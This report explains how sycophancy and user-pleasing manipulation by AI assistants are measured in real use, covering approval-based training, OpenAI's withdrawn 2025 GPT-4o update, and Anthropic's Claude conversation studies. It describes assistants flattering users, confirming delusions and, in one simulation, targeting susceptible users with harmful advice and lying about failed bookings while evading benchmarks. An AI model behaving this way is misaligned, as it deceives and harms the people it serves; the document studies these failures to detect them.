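# Signs in Real Use That AI Assistants Manipulate Users by Pleasing Them

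## What user-pleasing manipulation is and why laboratory tests can miss it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from a huge body of writing. They then go through further training meant to make their replies useful, and part of it relies on human approval. Paid raters compare replies, users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. People mostly like replies that are right and clear, but they also like replies that agree with them, so training on approval can make a model more likely to give both kinds.

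Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. User-pleasing manipulation is influence that wins a user's approval or continued use by means the user would object to on reflection, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers usually test for such behaviour in the laboratory, with prompts that researchers write in advance. The alternative is a deployment signal, a statistic that covers many real users or conversations. Whether deployment signals are worth collecting depends on what the laboratory tests miss.

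### Warmth, persuasion and honest mistakes

The meaning of sycophancy has widened over time. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it from the early observation that models repeat a user's preferred answer to the now popular definition, a preference for matching the user's beliefs over telling the truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, added social sycophancy, in which the assistant affirms the user's actions or self-image. In one of their examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant answers that the user's actions make sense. The older definition misses this case because the assistant contradicts the user's stated belief while telling them what they hoped to hear.

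The wider definition is hard to apply because decent replies often contain sympathy and encouragement too. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope, and the reply moves towards that cue in a way that makes it less accurate, less critical of the premise or less complete about alternatives. Under this rule, sympathy for someone whose business has failed is not sycophantic unless it replaces a warning that their next business plan has the same flaw. Changing position after the user brings new evidence is also acceptable. The team has tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is not yet clear how consistently people can apply it.

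Sycophancy also has to be distinguished from honest error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user's own message conveys. A model that gives everyone the wrong date for a battle is incompetent, whereas one that gives the right date when asked neutrally but the wrong date to a user who has already guessed wrong is sycophantic. Telling the two apart requires comparing answers to both versions of the question. Such pairs are easy to arrange in a laboratory but hard to find in usage logs, where each user asks in only one way.

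*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person is able to weigh consciously, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people judge. An assistant that talks a user out of a bad loan by setting out the interest payments is persuading, even if the advice is unwelcome. A sycophantic reply is not always manipulative, since someone who asks for a pep talk and knows it is one has nothing to object to later. An assistant can also manipulate a customer without agreeing with anything, for example by hiding a failed booking to keep the customer happy.

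### The dispute over intent

Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires an intention to lead the other person astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a counterexample from Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Many people would still call this manipulative. The entry also considers software that tries out variants of a platform and keeps whatever raises engagement. Such a program could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could keep the intent requirement and deny that the program manipulates, drop the requirement, or speak of manipulation in a looser sense. *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers another option by defining a manipulator as someone who is careless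 about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that courts could impute intent to an AI system from its designers' aims or from effects the designers could have foreseen.

People who work with usage data have a practical reason to define manipulation by its effects rather than by intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed ways to make intent measurable and found that some of the criteria are hard to check without access to the system's goals and its internal model of the world, which language models do not readily expose. Usage data does not provide that access, but it does show effects, such as when people complain, express regret, or try to stop using the assistant and come back. Requiring intent would also exclude the central case, manipulation that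 emerges from a system's automated behaviour without anyone planning it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds this gap in accounts of manipulation based on trickery.

Judging manipulation by its effect lets an analyst who disapproves of people's choices always attribute them to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that two well-known economists treated poorer consumers this way. That is a good reason to make the user's own objection the standard, but this is hard to measure because most users never record what they think on reflection.

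### How approval becomes behaviour

The path from a thumbs-up to a changed assistant has four steps.

1. Someone rates a reply. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not simply take their side.
2. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any reply a score. In the usual design, the difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that people prefer one reply to the other.
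3. Developers then optimise the assistant against the reward model. They adjust it to earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour.
4. Replies that win approval become more common, whatever earned the approval. If developers collect ratings on the new replies, the cycle starts again.

Shapira and colleagues work out what the third step does in an idealised case. After optimisation, the probability that the assistant gives reply y to prompt x is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)), where π₀(y|x) is the original assistant's probability of giving that reply, r(x,y) is the reward, and β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the original assistant agreed with mistaken users 30% of the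 time, the optimised one agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 76% at β = 5. At the two higher values, a mild preference among raters has made agreement the assistant's usual behaviour. If the original assistant never agreed with the mistake, optimisation would not make it start.

Approval training does not always have this effect. The same team took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Correction therefore scored better on most prompts, at least for questions with a correct answer. The comparison is much harder to make for questions without one, such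 as those about a quarrel with one's sister.

Companies now train models using written specifications of how a model should behave as well as human approval, but human feedback still has a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT‑4o in 2025, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

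### A simulation of training on user feedback

A model usually knows little about the paid raters who score its answers, so it can't tailor its flattery to any one of them, but users reveal a great deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give the ratings. Over repeated rounds, they trained the assistant towards conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

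When every simulated user was open to this kind of influence, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged drug use in therapy-like chats and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, with background details that implied they were gullible or over-dependent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

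Standard benchmarks barely detected this behavior. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed flat even when all users were susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores matched those of the untrained model. The attempted fixes did not solve the problem either. Extra safety training improved the benchmark scores but left most of the harm in the therapy chats. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began to steer users away from booking at all.

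The experiment shows that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it happens. Its users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. Later work with real people supports parts of the causal chain. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic assistant, and Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs-up rates were above average in Claude conversations with disempowerment potential, Anthropic's measure of whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Neither study tested whether deployed assistants also single out susceptible users, the most troubling behaviour in the experiment.

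### What a prepared test leaves out

Many benchmarks consist of a single question, or a question and one challenge, so they can miss manipulation that shows only over many exchanges. A real user may return to the same grievance for weeks without any single reply looking bad. Test accounts also tend to start empty, whereas some products remember their users. Williams and colleagues warn that a memory feature could tie harmful behaviour to one person's profile, and a tester with a blank account would not see that behaviour.

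Participants in a test also have nothing at stake, but this does not necessarily make the measured effect smaller. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who read an invented dilemma and a sycophantic reply rated the user's conduct about 2 points more justified on a seven-point scale than participants who read a non-sycophantic reply. The difference was about 1 point among people who discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. Neither experiment could capture what happened afterward, such as whether someone never made an apology.

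Laboratory tests can also include too few vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations, so a set of 300 typical prompts would contain about one such case. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. Benchmark questions are often tidier than what real users type, and a model that can distinguish dependent users from independent ones might also distinguish tests from real use. But the 2024 result doesn't depend on the model recognising a test, because the benchmarks lacked the cue that triggered the behaviour.

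### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

Even realistic tests can miss rare failures. If an assistant fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that n passes cannot rule out at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,000.

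For a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 means up to 100,000 failures a day. A developer would need three million tests with no failures to lower that upper limit to 100 a day.

The average failure rate can hide a higher rate among susceptible users. Suppose that these users account for 2% of conversations and that all failures occur in those conversations. A representative set of 3,000 tests would include about 60 of them. Even if none of the 60 failed, the failure rate among susceptible users could still be 3/60, or 5%.

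These figures are favourable because they assume that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every failure. But 3,000 rewordings of 30 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. Williams and colleagues found that language models acting as graders recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtler nudges.

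### The signals from real use

Real use includes the long conversations and the susceptible users, but researchers can't control who says what. Theme analysis sorts conversations automatically so that analysts see rates and summaries instead of the conversations themselves. A user gives an immediate rating during or just after a reply, and a delayed judgement once the consequences have had time to appear. Regret markers are words showing that a user wishes they had not believed or acted on what the assistant said. Pushback occurs when either the user or the assistant challenges what the other has said. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period. It is a poor measure of dependence, which is reliance that a user finds hard to reduce or that displaces their own judgement or other support.

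| Signal | What analysts see | Who holds the data | Most obvious innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation themes | Rates of patterns such as one-sided validation | The company that runs the assistant | The mix of users or topics changed |
| Immediate ratings against delayed judgements | Approval at first, disappointment later | The company has the ratings; later judgements need a follow-up survey | Good advice turned out badly by chance |
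| Regret markers and pushback | Users who wish they had not followed a reply, or who dispute it | The company, or researchers with donated chats | The user regrets their own decision, or the assistant was right |
| Dependence and return patterns | Heavy use that persists after attempts to cut down | The company has the logs; users know whether they tried to stop | The assistant is useful |
| Outside complaints and surveys | Reports of harm, and answers to questionnaires | Regulators, researchers and journalists | Publicity brought in more reports |

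## The 2025 ChatGPT flattery update and what each measure showed

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had run laboratory tests and tried the model on real users before the release, and most of the results supported releasing it.

### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it started reaching users on 24 April, and everyone had it by 25 April. Users immediately began to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other users baited the model into absurd praise.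 In an exchange reported in Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026, a user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and the model replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. These exchanges showed that the model would flatter people who provoked it, but not how often it flattered other users.

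OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

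That earlier version also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only to the late March version, because an older model would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version.

OpenAI blamed short-term feedback in a brief first statement, then published a detailed explanation of the training and release checks on 2 May.

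### What the checks indicated before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those from tests of behaviour. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Poor results on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but those evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and did not cover everyday flattery such as praise for a bad business plan.

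OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use with those of users on the old model. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Although the test covered real people asking their own questions, its measures could not distinguish replies that users liked for being right from replies they liked for being flattering, and a larger test would have made the favourable result more precise without fixing this.

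OpenAI also trained this update with a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside the others that scored the model's replies. It changed how the model used memory and fresher data as well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

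An example with invented numbers shows how a check of this kind can fail. Suppose the primary reward scores an agreeing reply 0.5 lower than a correcting one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward counts at half weight, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 lower overall, and at full weight it scores 0.3 higher. Suppose also that the assistant starts out agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues with β = 5, training would lower that rate to 21% at half weight and raise it to 66% at full weight. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either explanation.

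The good A/B test result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs data served as both a reward in training and a measure in the test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

The only unfavourable result came from OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

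### Why the favourable measures prevailed

OpenAI says it had to choose between positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few testers. It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and it has since called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake of the episode and criticises the company for putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' vibe checks. The testers were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had no formal rule that a problem with a model's personality could stop a launch.

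The New York Times also reported on how often users returned, a commercial measure that OpenAI's explanations do not spell out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees told them that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's account of the A/B test mentions only "usage patterns", which may or may not include return rates.

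The two accounts also differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem, though in both, testers noticed something that the numbers did not show. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had felt off, and the article describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a vague unease about style, though the Slack discussion may never have become a formal finding.

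It is uncertain how much the return figures influenced the decision. The article concludes that performance metrics outweighed other considerations, but users also preferred HH's replies, and either result could have led OpenAI to launch the update. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) later confirmed that the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful enough to return to. The post does not connect this tracking to the April decision. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both a useful assistant and a flattering one could bring people back every day, so OpenAI cannot tell from the return rate alone which it has built.

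After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its first statement, OpenAI had made the promise closest to the cause of the failure, saying it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. By August it said it had changed its use of feedback and was still improving its long-term measures, but it did not describe them.

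Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How far one case goes

The episode shows that users' approval of an assistant, and probably their rate of return, can rise while its behaviour gets worse. However, OpenAI's two explanations give no approval rates from the A/B test and no estimate of how often the April model was sycophantic. The evidence for the rise in daily return comes from employees' accounts, which also give no figure.

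One case is also not enough to estimate how often this happens. The April update, HH, drew attention because its flattery was crude enough for people to mock within hours. The March version was also sycophantic, by Altman's account, yet it stayed in place until HH replaced it, and OpenAI then restored it as the fix. An update that raised approval through subtler flattery might never have drawn attention.

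OpenAI might have detected the flattery by asking its test users again a few weeks later, but nothing in the record shows that this would have worked. Someone praised for a cafe idea may drop it within days and have nothing to regret. Other users grew so attached to GPT‑4o that they protested when OpenAI later withdrew it, and they might have rated it as favourably after a few weeks as they did at first.

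A prepared test might have been enough to catch this flattery, so the case is partly an argument for better laboratory tests. The April model flattered people whoever they were and from the first reply, and flattery this blatant should show up when testers ask a model about a few terrible business ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

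### Measuring sycophancy in live traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published in August with the company's next major model, compares sycophancy in GPT-5's main chat version and the most recent GPT-4o, using early A/B tests. In a random sample of assistant replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This direct measurement was a real advance on April, when OpenAI had measured users' approval but not sycophancy. Because an A/B test runs both models over the same period, the difference is also less likely to come from seasonal changes in what users talk about.

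The card's section on sycophancy does not give the rate for either model, so a 75% fall could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. It also omits the sample size, the margin of error, how the grader defined sycophancy, and how often the grader was wrong. The baseline was the version of GPT‑4o in use at the time, so the percentages do not compare GPT‑5 with the withdrawn April update.

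An average over replies can also hide uneven progress. If each group's volume of replies stayed the same, a 69% fall would leave 31% of the old number of sycophantic replies. In the extreme case, these could all have gone to one group of users who saw no improvement, while everyone else stopped receiving them. OpenAI's split between free and paying users would not reveal this group if the group included both.

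The card also reports an offline score, which fell from 0.145 for GPT‑4o to 0.052 for GPT‑5's main chat version. The offline set consists of fixed messages that could elicit a bad response, so the score is not a rate for ordinary conversations, although Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* presents the change as a drop in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that training against measurable sycophancy may leave forms that people do not notice. The live result would be stronger evidence if its grader were separate from the one used in training, which the card does not specify.

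This was still the figure in circulation more than a year later. In October 2026, Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI had claimed a reduction of more than two-thirds with GPT‑5. OpenAI has shown that it can estimate absolute rates for other behaviour. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would contain output that potentially broke its harassment policy, before other safeguards acted.

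That estimate came from replaying real conversations. OpenAI takes recent chats, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. In the worst miss for GPT‑5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using a browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2.

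With a good grader for sycophancy, a replay could have checked the April candidate on real conversations before anyone used it. But because a replay tests one reply at a time, it would have missed any effect that builds as the user and the model respond to each other. The team's main data also excluded temporary chats and people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

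OpenAI has also searched live conversations for signs that users are becoming unhappy. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. This search would tend to miss successful flattery, which leaves people in a better mood.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update, lists no sycophancy evaluation in its contents. It does cover the related but separate concerns of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The new model did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in any of the three areas during online experiments. The card gives no figures for those experiments, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed.

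## Counting conversation patterns without reading the conversations

OpenAI's figures for sycophancy in live traffic depended on software that graded the replies. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a fuller account of how this kind of theme analysis works, and has used its tool, Clio, in two studies of what Claude tells people about their lives. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with paying people to read the chats instead: users confide private matters, and no team could get through the millions of messages sent each day.

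### From a chat to a theme

Suppose that someone tells Claude about a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. Clio processes the chat in six steps.

1. A language model reads the chat and writes a short description that answers a question set by the analyst, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the description might be "the user asks who was at fault in a family argument".
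2. Another program converts the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a map reference. Descriptions with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share no words.
3. A method called k-means sorts the positions into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns every description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
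4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This aggregation threshold protects privacy, though it can also remove a rare harm from view.
5. A language model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A final automated audit reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

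Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them into the right categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. But topics are easier to classify than sycophancy. A chat about a family argument has the same topic whatever Claude replied, while judging whether the reply was sycophantic requires a view of what a fair reply would have been. The team also warns that the model writing the descriptions can miss sarcasm or invent details, and recommends treating Clio's output as leads to investigate.

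### Rates and summaries

Studies built on Clio produce two kinds of result. The first is a rate, which the analyst gets by counting how many chats a classifier places at each level of a scale. The classifier here is a language model with written instructions, and it finds only what those instructions describe.

The second is a set of cluster summaries, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to define. They are a poor basis for counting, because several clusters may describe the same behaviour and a label may not fit every chat in its cluster. They are also less direct evidence than they appear, because the phrases in quotation marks are illustrations written by a model, not verbatim quotations from users.

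Rates and clusters can each reveal errors in the other. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them. When they clustered the flagged chats, one group contained users who did the reverse and made Claude address them as "Master". This was the second most common of the five roles they found. If they had reported only the rate, they would have counted these users as submissive.

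### Disempowerment potential in a week of Claude chats

That classifier was part of *Who's in Charge?*, which Sharma and colleagues released in January 2026. They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded chats with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and chats in which the user showed malicious intent. The remaining 110,233 went to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

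Opus rated each chat for three kinds of disempowerment potential. Reality distortion concerns false beliefs, value judgement distortion concerns moral verdicts the user leaves to the assistant, and action distortion concerns personal decisions or messages the user hands over. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make these worse, including the user's vulnerability. Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe.

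The reality scale comes closest to measuring sycophancy. A chat counts as mild if Claude flatters the user or lets a minor error pass. It counts as moderate if Claude keeps validating questionable beliefs, or does so once when the stakes are high, for example by agreeing that a neighbour is spying through the television. It counts as severe if Claude explicitly confirms delusions. In one example from the instructions, a user plans to invest their life savings in Bitcoin according to the phases of the moon, and Claude says this could be "a genuine edge". Role-play that the user knows to be fiction does not count.

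Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and was the most common of the three severe kinds. Most everyday flattery is too mild to count as severe, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude is sycophantic. The sample contained about 1,140 of these conversations, enough to keep random sampling error to around 6% of the estimate in either direction. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases at the same rate. They expect rates to differ a good deal between companies, so the calculation illustrates scale and does not measure any other product.

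The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, counting all three kinds together. The figure was about 5% each for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The overall rate could therefore fall if more programmers used Claude, even if Claude treated people who ask about their relationships no differently.

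The 8% includes people who asked Claude to write a whole message to a partner, sent it and were content with the result, so it is not a rate of manipulation. A single transcript also seldom shows whether a user later objected.

To find out how beliefs became distorted, the team grouped 7,200 chats with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters. Opus then labeled the mechanism in each cluster's summary, and the team weighted the labels by cluster size. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody can know. Outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most clusters the distortion grew as the chat went on. In some of the severe clusters, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences at work as proof that the user was the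 target of a conspiracy.

The ranking of mechanisms suggests that Claude distorted users' beliefs mainly by agreeing with them, so it is useful evidence on user-pleasing manipulation. The exact shares are less reliable than the ranking because chats were counted by cluster. A cluster held about 55 chats on average, and if its summary mentioned a mechanism, all of its chats counted towards that mechanism. If it mentioned two, they all counted towards both.

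### Sycophancy when people ask for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy directly. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. The unique-user filter keeps heavy users from dominating the rates, whereas someone who opens fifty chats a week can appear many times in a random sample of conversations like the December study's.

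Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the chats on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion to the merit of an idea, and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for more sycophantic conversations than spirituality, around 1,100 or a third of the total, because they made up 12% of guidance chats. Claude sometimes declared the other person in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and sometimes read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user had asked it to look for it.

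The 9% is much higher than the 0.076% from December partly because it counts only conversations that sought guidance. Those were about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance made up roughly 0.5% of the total, and most of it would have been much milder than confirming a delusion.

A grader has only the user's side of a quarrel, as Claude did, so it can't determine who was right. It can detect verdicts that are more confident than the user's account supports. It is reasonable to count these as bad advice, but some of the partners Claude condemned may have behaved as badly as the users claimed. In a laboratory test, researchers could also give Claude the partner's side of the same quarrel and compare its answers.

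User pushback may partly explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship chats, according to the study. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of these chats, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side. Some of the gap between conversations with and without pushback could also come from the grading, because one criterion is whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and it can fail that criterion only when a user challenges it.

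### From the finding to Opus 4.7

Anthropic used these results in training its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified the kinds of user pushback that drew sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship scenarios around them. For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave.

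To test the new models, the researchers used real guidance chats in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. They gave the new model the first part of each chat as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded its next reply. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic opening makes a frank reply harder. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic across guidance as a whole.

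In one example of what the grader was looking for, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept reversing its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The test improves on a set of invented questions because it uses real chats and deliberately makes them difficult. However, it measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, so it does not show whether the 25% rate in ordinary relationship chats also halved. Finding out would require a new sample of live conversations and the same grader. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between the models. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship scenarios and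 one without, would show how much the scenarios contributed.

Claude graded both the training replies and the chats in the study, so, as with GPT‑5, training may have removed only the flattery that Claude can recognise. The researchers did check a small subset of the grades by hand, using chats that users had given them permission to read.

### How many people ask ChatGPT for advice

OpenAI has similar concerns about ChatGPT, judging by an internal document that an employee gave to the New York Times. Clubic, a French technology site, summarises Kashmir Hill's article of 29 November 2026. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concerned difficulties with other people. OpenAI's model behaviour team had found that ChatGPT could amplify users' emotions and that it started analysing before it had enough context. It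 also gave firm answers to questions whose answers it could not know, such as whether a partner's feelings would return.

These faults closely resemble those Anthropic found in Claude, but the press reports give no rate for any of them. Infobae, an Argentine news site, adds that the figures do not show how many different people ask for such advice, how often they ask, or whether they act on it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that the company had worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT handle difficult relationship questions.

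OpenAI's published research gives a much lower figure for personal conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated, privacy-preserving classifier on a representative sample of chats. It found that 1.9% concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* puts the largest category, "practical guidance", at 28.3%, but this category includes help with schoolwork and workout tips.

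Nearly half of 15% is about 7%, almost four times the published 1.9%. The gap could come from people confiding in ChatGPT more between the two counts, or from a difference in categories. A question about how to handle a difficult boss might count as life advice in one scheme and as practical guidance in another. Anthropic's 6% for Claude uses a third definition, so these numbers cannot show whether people rely on one assistant more than the other.

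Other published analyses mostly describe what people use assistants for. Tamkin and colleagues cite a study that identified 25 broad categories of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and another that identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations in order to study bias. Knowing these uses helps an analyst decide where to look for sycophancy, but measuring it requires grading the replies.

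### When most flags are wrong

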